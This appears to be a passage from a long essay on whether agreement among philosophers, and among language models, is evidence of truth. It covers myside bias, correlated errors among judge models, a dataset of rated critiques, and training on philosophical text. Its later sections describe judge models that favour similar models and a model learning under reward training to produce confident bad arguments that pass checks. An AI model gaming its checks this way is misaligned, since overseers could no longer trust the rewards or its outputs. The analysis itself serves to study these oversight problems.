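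If philosophers have this bias, their chance of ending up with the right answer depends heavily on whether they started with it. Suppose that 80% of those who start with the right answer keep it, and 20% of those who start with the wrong one switch. Then 56% end up right if 60% started out right, but only 44% do if 40% started out right. We would already have to know the right answer to tell which case we are in.

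Smith allows for exceptions. Most people believe in an external world before they study philosophy, and if they are right, bias helps them stay right. Bias may also be weaker on questions few people care about beforehand, such as the rules of modal logic, than on the question of whether there is a god. But students can become attached to abstract theories early in their careers, as Cohen's contemporaries may have done, so Smith doesn't think we can safely tell which questions are free of bias.

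### Objections

The figures above assume that bias protects true and false beliefs equally. If good arguments are even slightly easier to find for the truth, more people will switch towards it than away from it. Suppose 30% of those who start out wrong switch, instead of 20%. If 45% of a group start out right, 52.5% will then end up right. Myside bias slows this process without reversing it, so the evidence for bias doesn't by itself show that philosophers are incompetent in Condorcet's sense. Smith can reply that we have no good reason to think philosophical arguments favour the truth, but that is a much more general doubt, and the experiments on bias don't support it.

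Some philosophers change their minds about views they are known for. Frank Jackson argued that a scientist who knew every physical fact about colour would still learn something on first seeing red, and that the mind is therefore not purely physical. Jackson later rejected both the argument and its conclusion. Smith replies that myside bias is only a tendency, so we should expect a few conversions. That is right, but conversions may also be better evidence than the votes of people who never changed their minds, because the converts had to overcome the bias. If most converts on some question moved in the same direction, that would be a reason to take their new view more seriously, unless they were following a fashion.

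Smith's second premise is too strong as stated. Suppose someone thinks that 101 philosophers are each right either 55% or 45% of the time. If they consider the two rates equally likely, they learn nothing from the majority view, as Smith says. But if they give 60% probability to the higher rate, they should be about 57% confident that the majority is right. A larger group would raise that confidence, but never above 60%. Agreement can therefore be weak evidence even without good reason to trust the group.

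The 50% threshold also applies only to questions with two answers. Smith notes that others have extended the theorem to questions with more. If there are four rival theories, and each philosopher has a 40% chance of choosing the true one and a 20% chance of choosing each of the others, the most popular theory in a large group will almost certainly be the true one, even though each philosopher is more likely to be wrong than right. The extension lowers the level of competence the theorem requires, but it doesn't help if most philosophers start out with the same wrong theory.

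Scientists have myside bias too, but Smith argues that they have fewer opportunities to indulge it, so the argument doesn't make their agreement worthless. Philosophers disagree about what counts as evidence, including whether intuitions do, so they can choose the evidence that suits them. They also settle fewer questions by collecting data than scientists do. In the eighteenth century, defenders of phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly release, kept revising their theory to fit new experiments until the revisions became too strained for chemists to accept.

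Mathematicians agree without experiments, so data can't fully explain agreement. Mathematicians and chemists both have a check that someone who dislikes the result still has to accept. Philosophers have such a check for whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Their agreement that Arrhenius's five conditions are inconsistent is good evidence, because people who wanted to keep all five have looked for a mistake in the proof.

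### Does disagreement still show failure?

Smith concludes that philosophers should stop being embarrassed by their lack of consensus. If consensus is no sign of truth, it makes little sense to require it for progress, and philosophers can still make progress by clarifying concepts or finding new possible answers.

Disagreement can be informative even if agreement is not. When a question has one right answer, everyone who gives a different answer is wrong. On Newcomb's problem, the more popular answer has only 39% support, so at most 39% of philosophers have the right answer, whichever it is. We can work this out without knowing anything about bias or independence. An even split on a yes-or-no question shows that half of those who answered are wrong, which supports Smith's first premise. Disagreement is therefore evidence that philosophers as a group have not found the answer, though it doesn't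 show that they have achieved nothing else.

### Who becomes a specialist

A group can also agree because of who joined it. The best-known example is the philosophy of religion, where most specialists are theists and most other philosophers are not. An earlier survey by the philosopher Helen de Cruz started an argument about whether non-specialists should defer to the specialists. The blog post *Quick Links* (2012) recounts the main reply, which was that believers select themselves into the field and then judge its arguments with a bias.

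Self-selection could produce the whole difference. Imagine 1,000 philosophers, of whom 200 believe in God. If 38 of the believers and 11 of the 800 others choose the philosophy of religion, 78% of the specialists will be believers, compared with 17% of the other philosophers. These are the proportions in the 2020 survey, and in this example nobody has changed their mind. Believers would have to be about 14 times as likely as others to choose the subject. That is a large ratio but not an absurd one, since believers have a personal reason to care about the subject.

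The competing explanations predict different things about how people's views develop.

| Explanation | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| The arguments for God are good, and specialists know them best | Students of the subject become more likely to believe, whatever they thought at first |
| Believers choose the subject | Students who choose it already believe more often than their classmates, and their views change little |
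| Unbelievers leave the subject | The share of believers rises with seniority, although few people change their minds |
| Study strengthens whatever people already think | Believers and unbelievers both become more confident |

A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations, because it doesn't record what people believed before they specialized. More than one may be true. If unbelievers leave because they find the arguments weak, the agreement among those who remain leaves out the negative judgment of people who also knew the arguments. *Religious beliefs and philosophical views* (de Cruz, 2018) cites Paul Draper and Ryan Nichols, who argue that cognitive bias and group influence affect the philosophy of religion more than other parts of philosophy.

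The same caution applies to philosophers as a whole. About 67% accepted or leaned towards atheism in 2020, and people often cite this online as evidence against God. The essay *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?* argues that this inference is too quick, because unbelievers may be more likely to study philosophy, or believers more likely to study theology instead.

Journal editors also select for original work, as Smith notes, so a philosopher who simply agrees with the accepted view has little to publish. This can make a field look more divided than it is. But it can also hide dissent, because someone who still thinks that knowledge is justified true belief may have no new argument for that view.

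### Is agreement the goal?

Helton (2022), in *Viewpoint Convergence as a Philosophical Defect*, uses the term *pro-convergence thesis* for the view that an ideal philosophical community would largely agree on the core questions. Helton asks us to imagine two huge communities of philosophers that each last for centuries. In one, nearly everyone agrees about what we can know and how we should live, and people argue only about the details. In the other, no answer stays popular for long, and some members argue that they don't exist, while others argue that nobody else exists.

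Helton finds it obvious that something is wrong with the community that agrees, but thinks the one that disagrees could be ideal. Helton still has this impression even if nobody is under pressure to conform and everyone has an open mind. If the impression is correct, lasting agreement on at least some core questions is a sign that a community has gone wrong, which Helton calls the *anti-convergence thesis*. If it is mistaken, Helton thinks the best explanation for it is *philosophical primitivism*, the view that our present methods are so unsuited to philosophy that we can't imagine how they would lead a large community to agree for good reasons.

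Some philosophers don't share the impression. Helton replies that they still have to explain why such agreement is so hard to imagine. More sophisticated methods don't seem to make agreement easier, because they often produce new positions. For example, when philosophers began to examine the purpose of the debate about the nature of truth, some concluded that several accounts of truth are correct, which added to the disagreement.

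A less dramatic explanation is that agreement looks suspicious when there is no apparent way to check it. Nobody suspects mathematicians of a defect because they all agree that there are infinitely many primes, since anyone can check the proof. Helton describes no comparable check behind the philosophers' agreement, so it is natural to suspect habit or shared teachers. On this explanation, agreement isn't bad in itself, and present methods can still be useful. They can rule out some views, as Lewis's result about "if" shows, even if they never settle the biggest questions.

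Diversity of views can help a community find the truth even if the goal is to agree on it. People with myside bias are good at finding faults in views they reject, so a theory gets its most careful criticism from its opponents. If everyone accepts the theory, nobody has much reason to look for a counterexample. This is a much better reason to want disagreement while a question is open than to want people to keep defending a theory after someone has refuted it.

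What counts as ideal also depends on what philosophers are trying to do. Chalmers thinks most of them mainly want to find the truth. Helton suspects that much of philosophy's appeal, in Helton's own case, was that its questions seemed impossible to settle. Helton also says that at least some philosophers link this to the subject's value.

### Agreement among language models

Agreement among language models, like agreement among jurors, is stronger evidence of truth when their errors are independent. Researchers can test for independence on questions with known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random choices among the three wrong answers would have matched 33% of the time.

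Shared errors limit what a vote can achieve. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, which was below the best single model's 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Not every shared error was a shared misconception, because a few of the hardest questions were unfair, for instance because they concerned a document the models could not see.

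*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine judge models were equivalent to about two independent votes. The models, from seven families, read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges of the same accuracy. When at least one dissented, the majority was wrong 36.9% of the time. Agreement among the models was therefore evidence that they were right, but far weaker evidence than agreement among nine independent judges would have been.

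Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth four to six independent votes on such tasks. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the models, since the "right" answer was whatever most of 100 people had said, and the people may have been wrong in some of the cases counted as shared errors by the models. But on a different test with firmer answers, the nine models were again worth about two independent votes.

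Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports the same trend, and also finds that judge models give higher marks to models that make similar mistakes to their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three companies and were each right 91–93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

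Discussion between models may not help either. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) gave groups of models the starting answers of 100 groups of people who had discussed a logic puzzle. The models reached full agreement much more often than the people did. When Shao changed the puzzle so that the models could not rely on a memorized solution, groups of models in reasoning mode agreed almost unanimously, mostly on wrong answers.

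Shared training data is an obvious possible cause of shared errors. Companies train their models on much of the same text, which corresponds to the evidence in Dietrich and List's courtroom. If the text favours a wrong answer, adding more models that learned from it makes the majority more likely to give that answer. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) found that four models from different developers made errors in the same direction about the world's writing systems, and attributed this to their shared training material. But historians dispute some of the answers it counted as correct, and none of these experiments varied the training data to see whether the errors changed. Hossain and colleagues say that their experiment doesn't identify the cause.

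Mixing different kinds of models seems to help. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to six leading ones, the effective number of judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But the majority's accuracy on the same test rose only from 90% to 91.5%, still below the 93.3% that the three models from different companies achieved alone.

Nobody can count errors this way on most of the philosophical questions people care about. If nine models all favour compatibilism, they may be repeating what they learned from philosophers, most of whom favour it too. Counting the models as nine further votes would then be like counting the 99 people in Smith's example who follow the hundredth. The models' agreement would be stronger evidence if they had learned from separate bodies of text, for instance if one had read only European philosophy and another only Indian philosophy.

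## Rating arguments instead of conclusions

People who disagree about a philosophical thesis may still agree about whether an objection to it is any good. Teachers rely on this when they mark essays. A teacher who believes in free will can give a high mark to a student who argues against it. If such judgments are reliable, philosophers have a check they can apply without first knowing whether the thesis is true.

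Cooper and colleagues make this proposal for conceptual questions in general, in a paper they wrote in September 2025 and posted in July 2026. They claim that arguments are easier to evaluate than conclusions, especially when the evaluator knows what the other person has already said. Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism. Bob could object that people's moral judgments in trolley cases seem to depend on more than consequences, or that utilitarianism has problems when the amounts of welfare are infinite. Both objections are sensible if Alice hasn't addressed them. But the infinity objection would be nearly irrelevant if she had limited her claim to finite cases, and just mentioning trolleys would add little if she had already discussed utilitarianism's counterintuitive verdicts. The trolley objection challenges a more central part of her view, but it always depends on intuition, while Bob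 can easily state the infinity objection in a form that is hard to dispute. Alice and Bob could agree on these assessments of the objections and still disagree about utilitarianism.

Cooper and colleagues point out that few big philosophical debates have ended, but both sides often acknowledge the same arguments as important, and textbooks mostly teach arguments. This shows that philosophers agree about which arguments deserve attention, but not that they agree about how good those arguments are. The team's dataset helps measure this second kind of agreement.

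### The dataset and its rubric

Each item in the dataset consists of a *position*, a *critique* that tries to refute it, and ratings of the critique by one or more people. The dataset has 951 rated critiques of 442 positions, on subjects such as decision theory, ethics and politics. The team took many of the positions from books, blogs and students' coursework. Language models wrote about half of the critiques, and the team deliberately included some critiques on which its best judge models disagreed.

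Raters give each critique seven scores between 0 and 1:

- centrality, or how much it would matter to the position if the claims under attack were false
- strength, or how far the critique refutes those claims
- correctness, or what proportion of the critique is true
- clarity, or how well a careful reader can work out what it means
- dead weight, or how much of it contributes nothing
- single issue, or whether it sticks to one point
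- overall quality

Centrality and strength have fairly exact meanings. Suppose a position says that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, that either would imply Z, and that Z is therefore 75% likely. If X is false, Z is only 50% likely. That is a third less, so a critique of X has a centrality of about 1/3. Centrality multiplied by strength estimates how much of the whole position the critique refutes.

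Raters often divide the credit between centrality and strength differently, so the team compares only the product of the two scores. For example, four people rated the critique of approval voting in which Alice has a reason to vote tactically. Their strength scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.94, but the rater who gave the highest strength score gave almost the lowest centrality score. The products ranged only from 0.21 to 0.34, and the overall scores from 0.27 to 0.35.

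The rubric also has rules for common difficulties. Saying that most philosophers reject a view adds nothing to a critique's strength score, because it is not an argument about the view itself. Adding bad arguments to a good one lowers the correctness score but usually not the strength score. A critique that refutes only one of two equally plausible readings of a position gets a very low score. A critique also gets little credit for a point that is "priced in", meaning that anyone who held the position would already know and accept it.

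Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, and five other people supplied another 512 ratings. Except in some early cases, the raters could not see where a critique came from, though they could often tell when a language model had written it. According to an earlier announcement, *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, each rating took at least several minutes and sometimes more than half an hour. When two raters differed widely, they discussed the critique. Anyone who had overlooked something could add a new rating, but the original stayed on record. Cooper also rechecked the ratings that differed most from those of the best judge models.

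### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

Many philosophers think that nobody can derive a claim about what ought to be from premises that only describe what is. One position in the dataset claims to do it:

1. One of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The argument is valid. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. The premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes, and it can be true whatever Bertie ought to do. Similarly, a newspaper can report, without taking a side, that a minister thinks taxes ought to fall.

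Another critique is about the premise that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. For the argument to work, this premise has to imply that whenever she believes people ought to do something, they ought to do it, which is a moral claim. The same three people rated this critique 0.95, 1 and 1. In both critiques, the problem is a moral claim hidden in the premises, so a rater has to notice which premise each critique is about.

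Claude Opus 4 rated the bad critique 0.9. It correctly classified the first premise as describing a belief, which should have been enough to reject the critique, but still counted the "ought" inside the belief as a moral claim. Cooper and colleagues describe this as a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches the wrong verdict without much reasoning. They found that prompts with worked examples could make models reason more thoroughly and avoid some of these mistakes.

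The good critique's near-perfect scores are easier to challenge than the bad critique's low ones. If Aunt Dahlia had beliefs only about horses, the claim that all her beliefs are true would have no moral implications. A defender of the argument can therefore reply that this claim is factual and has moral consequences only when combined with facts about what she believes. Whether that reply is good depends on what counts as a moral claim, which is a conceptual question.

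### How far the raters agreed

Cooper and colleagues compare two sets of ratings by calculating a *loss*, a weighted average of the differences between them, which is 0 if they are identical. The overall score counts for half, the product of centrality and strength for a fifth, correctness and clarity for a tenth each, and the other two scores for a twentieth each. If the person found the critique too unclear to follow, only clarity and the overall score count. On the bad critique about Aunt Dahlia, Opus 4 differed from Cooper by 0.9 overall, 0.9 on the product and 1 on correctness, and agreed on the rest, so its loss was 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.1 = 0.73.

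The team tested agreement on a random sample of 52 critiques of 19 positions. Four people rated all of them, a fifth rated the first 43, and a sixth rated the first 23. The raters couldn't see each other's ratings at first. They then discussed the critiques for seven to eight hours over two meetings, with instructions not to change a rating merely because others disagreed. The table shows each rater's average loss, measured against the average of everyone's final ratings.

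| | All 52 critiques | The 23 that all six people rated |
|---|---|---|
| People's first ratings | 0.081 to 0.127 | 0.064 to 0.149 |
| People's final ratings | 0.058 to 0.069 | 0.044 to 0.065 |
| GPT-5, the best model tested | 0.169 | 0.153 |

After the discussions, nearly all the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less between any two raters. In one case, people with opposite views about a critique's conclusion largely agreed about how strong the critique was, as the proposal predicts.

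Much of the initial disagreement seems to have come from slips. Cooper's first ratings had a loss of 0.123, but rechecking them before any discussion brought this down to 0.077. Many of the large differences on correctness arose because someone had misjudged by eye how much of a critique was true.

The table makes people look somewhat better than they were, because each person's final ratings are part of the average. With four raters, a person's distance from the average of the other three is about a third larger than from the average of all four, so the highest final loss would be about 0.09 instead of 0.07. GPT-5's ratings weren't part of the average, so it had no such advantage. A fairer comparison uses Cooper's first ratings as the standard. On the 209 critiques that Cooper and Caspar Oesterheld both rated, Oesterheld's loss was 0.139 and GPT-5's was 0.208. The model was clearly worse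 than a second expert, but the gap was smaller than in the table.

Three disagreements stayed large. One was about how to interpret the text, and the raters continued to find each other's interpretations implausible.

Another critique concerned the position that poverty doesn't make people less free, because only interference by others can do that. It compares a person born without legs to one whose government removed their legs at birth. The objection is that it seems odd to call only the second person unfree to walk. Overall scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, depending on how compelling people found the comparison.

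The remaining disagreement was over a proposal that the state should make every district match the country's ethnic proportions, moving households if necessary. The critique was that people have a right to choose where they live. Someone who proposes forced relocation presumably knows that it restricts people's choices, and the raters disagreed about how much of the objection the proposer had already taken into account. Their scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70.

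This is good evidence that people can agree about arguments. It is weaker evidence that they agree about arguments *more than* about conclusions, because Cooper and colleagues don't report how much the raters disagreed about the 19 positions. The claim about context is also only partly tested. The team found that many disagreements arose because a text left its background unclear, and they reasonably infer that more context would help. A direct test would have people rate the same critiques with and without the background.

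### Who the raters were

Four of the six raters co-wrote the paper, and Cooper alone supplied 65% of the ratings. Cooper and Oesterheld both specialize in decision theory. A model that does well on the dataset has therefore mostly learned to match Cooper's judgments, which a few colleagues have checked. Other groups of raters may agree less. The five people who judged counterexamples for Drucker and Mahowald, for instance, agreed only modestly about which were genuine.

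Similar raters are a bigger problem when an argument relies on intuition, because they may all share the same mistaken intuition. One position is that selecting an embryo that will become a deaf child is morally similar to deafening a newborn. The critique of this position appeals to a *person-affecting* view, on which an act is wrong only if it is worse for somebody. The deaf child would not otherwise have existed, so the choice isn't worse for that child. Many people find this view intuitive, but there are well-known arguments against it, and a rater who takes them into account will give the critique a lower score. The raters tried to balance the view's intuitive appeal against these arguments, but not always in the same way.

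In the extreme case, a position openly assumes that one should take only the closed box in Newcomb's problem, and a critique simply rejects that assumption. Anyone who rates the critique's strength must then take a side on Newcomb's problem. Cooper and colleagues found that such cases caused much less disagreement than differences of interpretation did, but they acknowledge that this might not be true of other raters.

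### Language models as raters

To rank models, Cooper and colleagues also used a measure that depends only on which of two critiques of the same position is better. If a model puts them in the wrong order, the error is the difference between Cooper's overall scores. Reversing two critiques that Cooper gave 0.45 and 0.43 is an error of only 0.02, while reversing the two about Aunt Dahlia is an error of 1. The measure averages these errors over all pairs for a position, and then over all positions. Random ratings score 0.173.

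GPT-5 had the lowest error, at 0.080, compared with 0.146 for GPT-4o and 0.158 for GPT-3.5. A few small models did no better than chance. Within each company, newer and larger models usually did better. The team had not assumed this would happen, because companies might train newer models more aggressively to please users or make them less willing to question widely accepted ideas.

Having a model "think" through a problem at length before answering did not reliably help. In ten pairs of models that differed mainly in this respect, the thinking version did better in six, worse in three and the same in one, and most differences were small. Claude Opus 4.1 improved from 0.090 to 0.086 with thinking, but Claude Sonnet 4 worsened from 0.098 to 0.112. The team's best guess is that companies train this ability mainly on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and that it doesn't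 carry over to conceptual questions.

The prompt in this experiment asked every model to think step by step, so the experiment compared ordinary written reasoning with additional thinking. Its results therefore don't show that reasoning is useless for judging arguments. A 2026 follow-up, *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, compared reasoning with giving a rating immediately. In a small test, reasoning reduced the error of Claude Opus 4.8 from 0.065 to 0.050 and that of a smaller model, Qwen 3.6-27B, from 0.108 to 0.100.

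Newer models have since overtaken those in the original paper. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes an enlarged dataset, now called LMCA, with 1,461 critiques of 560 positions. Cooper rated all but 16 of the critiques. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, a model's score is now the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100. Correlation doesn't depend on the scale of the ratings, so a model whose ratings were all half the experts' average would still score 100. The team estimates that even an ideal judge would score only about 85, because the human ratings contain some noise.

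LMCA makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index. The rest comes from tests of logical consistency and of reasoning about decision theory. In August 2026 Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the index, 73.6, compared with an estimated maximum of about 91. Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expected the best models to begin approaching the limit on LMCA about a year later. LMCA could not measure improvement beyond that limit, because it counts every departure from the human ratings as an error, even when a model notices a flaw that all the raters missed.

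Other researchers have begun to use the ratings to look for side effects of training. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, 2026) trained models to avoid risky gambles and then checked whether they had become worse at judging arguments. Before training, two Gemma 4 models had average errors of 0.355 and 0.318, and the training did not measurably change either. Training the same models to adopt an unrelated personality made their ratings slightly worse. Dhoot and colleagues used their own prompt, so these errors can't be compared with the original paper's.

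### Judging the style instead of the argument

The model-written critiques in the original dataset are disproportionately weak, while the team's long critiques are almost always strong. A model could therefore rate critiques fairly well by recognizing who wrote them, without following the arguments.

Before training, Qwen 3.6-27B was biased in favour of model-written critiques, according to the follow-up post. In one part of the data, it gave 0.9 or more to 29% of the model-written critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower, but to only 10% of equally weak ones written by people. The model may have been reacting to fluent, confident prose. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the bias, since the researchers had chosen some of the model-written critiques because judge models overrated them.

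After training on the human ratings, Qwen gave none of these weak critiques 0.9 or more, and its ranking error moved about halfway towards that of Opus 4.8. It might have learned to give low ratings to anything that sounded like a language model. When the researchers had the critiques reworded to test this, the ratings hardly changed and the trained model kept its advantage, so it had not just memorized the original wording. It could still have relied on something that rewording preserves, such as a stock type of objection. The post also doesn't report how often the trained model rejected good critiques written by a language model. That figure matters because a judge that never gave high ratings to model-written critiques would also have accepted none of the weak ones.

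### From a good objection to a true conclusion

Even a perfect score for a critique doesn't show that a position's conclusion is false. If the critique of Aunt Dahlia's infallibility is right, this argument fails to derive an "ought" from an "is", but another might succeed. Under the rubric, raters imagine someone who found the position compelling and hadn't yet thought of any objections, and judge how much the critique should change that person's view. Someone who already knows the debate may have good reason to change their view much less.

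The ratings also don't show how to combine several critiques. Suppose two critiques are each strong enough to halve someone's confidence in a position. Someone who began certain of the position should end up 25% confident if the critiques identify separate problems, but 50% confident if they describe the same problem in different words. A good reply could restore some of the lost confidence, but the dataset rates only critiques.

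Cooper and colleagues think that evaluating arguments helps people reach conclusions, because people typically use arguments to reach them. That is some reason for optimism, but if there are strong arguments on both sides of the free will debate, people could become much better at judging individual arguments and still not know which side is right.

A reliable judge of arguments would still be useful. For instance, it could have rejected the bad objections that led Drucker and Mahowald's models to keep lengthening their definitions.

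## Training machines on the philosophical record

A language model learns most of its philosophy before anyone grades its arguments. In the first and longest stage of training, it learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, including philosophy books, student essays and online quarrels. These texts contradict each other, and nothing in them marks which are right.

Suppose that 60% of authors who write "so free will is" continue with "compatible with determinism", and 40% continue with "incompatible with determinism". A model predicts best by giving the two endings probabilities of 60% and 40%, whichever view is true. The training text also contains arithmetic mistakes, but these vary while the right answer recurs, so a model can pick it out. In philosophy, mistaken views recur as regularly as correct ones, because both have textbooks and followers.

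A model doesn't have to resolve these contradictions to predict well. After a page of Kant it should expect more Kant, and after a page by a utilitarian, more utilitarianism. It can learn several things this way:

- positions, such as what Kant thought about lying
- argumentative skill, such as seeing which premise an objection threatens
- the distribution of opinion, meaning how many philosophers hold each view and which views tend to go together

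Knowing what a philosopher believed, being able to argue for it, and knowing how many philosophers agree are separate abilities. A historian may know Kant's position without being able to defend it, a good debater can defend either side, and a pollster can count compatibilists without understanding what they believe. Of these abilities, only skill in argument gives a model much chance of improving on the philosophers it learned from. The text probably contains more evidence about which arguments are skillful than about which conclusions are true, since philosophers who reject a conclusion often concede that the argument for it is good. But as Cooper and colleagues point out, the text presumably mixes good and bad conceptual reasoning, so a model that has learned the good kind may not use it without some effort to bring it out.

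### Imitating philosophers

In an early experiment, Eric Schwitzgebel and others gave the language model GPT-3 extra training on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett and the model ten philosophical questions, and collected four answers to each from the model without selecting the best. *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023) reports that 425 people then tried to pick Dennett's answer out of the five. The 25 experts on Dennett's work were right 51% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing and the 80% the researchers had expected.

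Models have improved so much since then that these figures are mainly of historical interest. But even a perfect imitation of a philosopher would repeat that philosopher's mistakes. Dennett thought that free will was compatible with determinism, and Peter van Inwagen thinks it isn't, so perfect models of the two would contradict each other, and at least one would be wrong.

Models without such special training also tend towards particular positions. The informal test *how different llms answered philpapers 2020 survey* asked five models how they would answer questions from the survey if they had opinions. One replied that zombies are conceivable but impossible, which was also the most popular answer among philosophers. The answer alone doesn't show whether the model was following the arguments or just the majority.

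*Can Machines Philosophize?* (Pizzochero and Dellaferrera, 2025) compared whole groups of people with GPT-3.5's imitations of them. The model impersonated each of the 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science who had answered a survey about whether science describes the world as it really is. The prompt gave a physicist's field and experience, or a philosopher's position in the debate. The people and their imitations rated 30 statements, such as "Electrons exist", from 0 to 100. The average human and model ratings differed by about 8 points per statement for physicists and 9 for philosophers. The model was released before the survey was published, so it was not repeating published results.

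The imitations varied much less than the people, with standard deviations 12 to 15 points smaller on average. People's ratings were often spread almost evenly over the scale or bunched at one end, while the imitations' ratings formed a bell shape. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera also found the imitations' views more coherent than people's. However, their formula seems to give a perfect coherence score to anyone who rates every statement 50, so part of the difference may only reflect the imitations' more moderate ratings.

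More recent models show the same lack of variety. In *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, Shi and Haupt (2026) gave seven models the profiles of 277 philosophers, including their specialisms and where they took their doctorates, and asked how each philosopher would answer the PhilPapers questions. The variance of the real answers was 1.4 to 2.4 times that of the simulated ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave every simulated philosopher the same answer on ten of the 100 questions.

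The models also exaggerated the link between philosophers' specialisms and their views. In the 2020 survey, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than others to favour Aristotle's account of practical reason. Among the simulated philosophers, the gap averaged 69 points.

A model's answers can lack variety even if it has learned the real distribution. Suppose that 60% of philosophers with a certain profile are compatibilists. A model that must give one answer for each of them will be right most often if it always answers "compatibilist", which turns a 60–40 split into unanimity. Shi and Haupt used a setting that removes randomness from the answers, so this effect may well have contributed to the lack of variety in their results. According to *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), other researchers have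 found that models describe how opinion is distributed in a group better than they simulate its members. Someone who wants to know what philosophers think would therefore do better to ask a model for percentages than to poll simulated philosophers.

A model can also extract opinions from the texts themselves. Noichl, in *The purpose of philosophical AI will be*, had GPT-4o list the positions discussed in 1,025 papers on artificial intelligence and rate from −1 to 1 how far each author favoured them. GPT-4o found 6,059 positions. On a map of the results, papers for and against the same argument often formed separate groups. One was the Chinese room argument, which holds that a computer could answer questions in Chinese by following rules without understanding Chinese. Such a map could help a philosopher find the premise that two groups disagree about, but not decide whether to accept it.

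### Choosing what to imitate

Developers could instead train a model only on good philosophy. One reader of *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* suggested using the works of Derek Parfit and David Lewis, and perhaps the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

A new training method makes this idea more attractive. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026), a judge model learns to estimate whether an answer comes from a collection of reference answers, and a second model is rewarded for producing answers that the judge classifies as reference answers. The judge keeps learning during training, so superficial imitation stops working. In arithmetic, programming and chemistry, the method matched or outperformed automatic checks of correctness. Models trained this way also wrote summaries of medical research proposals that fooled human experts more often than summaries by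 leading models did.

In arithmetic, every reference answer is right, so a good enough judge can recognize a wrong answer because it doesn't resemble them. A collection of philosophy that includes both Parfit and Lewis contains conclusions that contradict each other, so an answer can resemble the collection perfectly and still be false. Philosophy is more like the research proposals, where the model learned what a good proposal looks like but this didn't show whether the research would work.

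Somebody also has to decide which philosophy is good. Another reader of Dai's post pointed out that analytic philosophers, who emphasize logic and precise argument, and phenomenologists, who start by describing experience, sometimes deny that the other group's work is philosophy. Dai hopes that people will eventually understand what each tradition is doing. He guesses that if they don't do so in time, developers will choose the texts by their own taste.

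### Combining checks

Developers could have a model produce many arguments and keep the ones that pass a check, instead of selecting texts. Suppose 10% of the model's arguments are good, and a check passes 90% of good arguments and 30% of bad ones. The table shows what happens to 1,000 arguments over several such checks.

| | Good arguments left | Bad arguments left | Share that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
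| Before any check | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| After one check | 90 | 270 | 25% |
| After two independent checks | 81 | 81 | 50% |
| After three independent checks | 73 | 24 | 75% |
| After three checks that share all their errors | 90 | 270 | 25% |

Each independent check triples the odds that a surviving argument is good, because it passes good arguments three times as often as bad ones.

Real checks usually fall somewhere between full independence and fully shared errors. Suppose that 90 of the bad arguments pass every check, perhaps because they rely on a mistaken intuition that everyone shares, and that the checks err independently on the rest. Each check still passes 30% of the bad arguments overall. Three checks then raise the share of good arguments to only 42%. A fourth lowers it slightly, because it rejects a tenth of the remaining good arguments but a smaller share of the remaining bad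 ones, most of which pass every check.

Using different kinds of checks therefore matters more than using many checks. Two judge models often make the same mistakes, whereas a proof assistant and a panel of philosophers probably err for different reasons. The quality of each check also matters. Drucker and Mahowald suggest their counterexample game as a challenge for developers who want systems that do philosophy more like philosophers. But a judge as lenient as theirs would raise the share of good arguments only from 10% to about 17%.

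### How training makes a check worse

The table describes how the checks sort a fixed set of arguments. But when a developer rewards a model for passing a check, the model learns to produce more arguments of the kinds that pass.

Suppose that the 270 bad arguments that pass the first check all sound confident and cite a famous philosopher, and that the 630 it rejects don't. With training, the model gradually stops producing arguments like the 630, until all its bad arguments resemble the 270 and pass. The check's false acceptance rate has risen from 30% to 100%, although the check hasn't changed.

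The training may still have helped. If the mix of good and bad arguments among those that pass stays the same, a quarter of the model's arguments are now good, up from a tenth. But sounding confident is often easier than arguing well, and if the model learns the easier way to pass, the share of good arguments can fall below a tenth. The average reward rises in both cases, so developers who look only at the reward can't tell which happened. Adding two more checks to the reward also helps less than the table suggests, because the model will then learn to produce bad arguments that pass all three.

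### Rewards without an answer key

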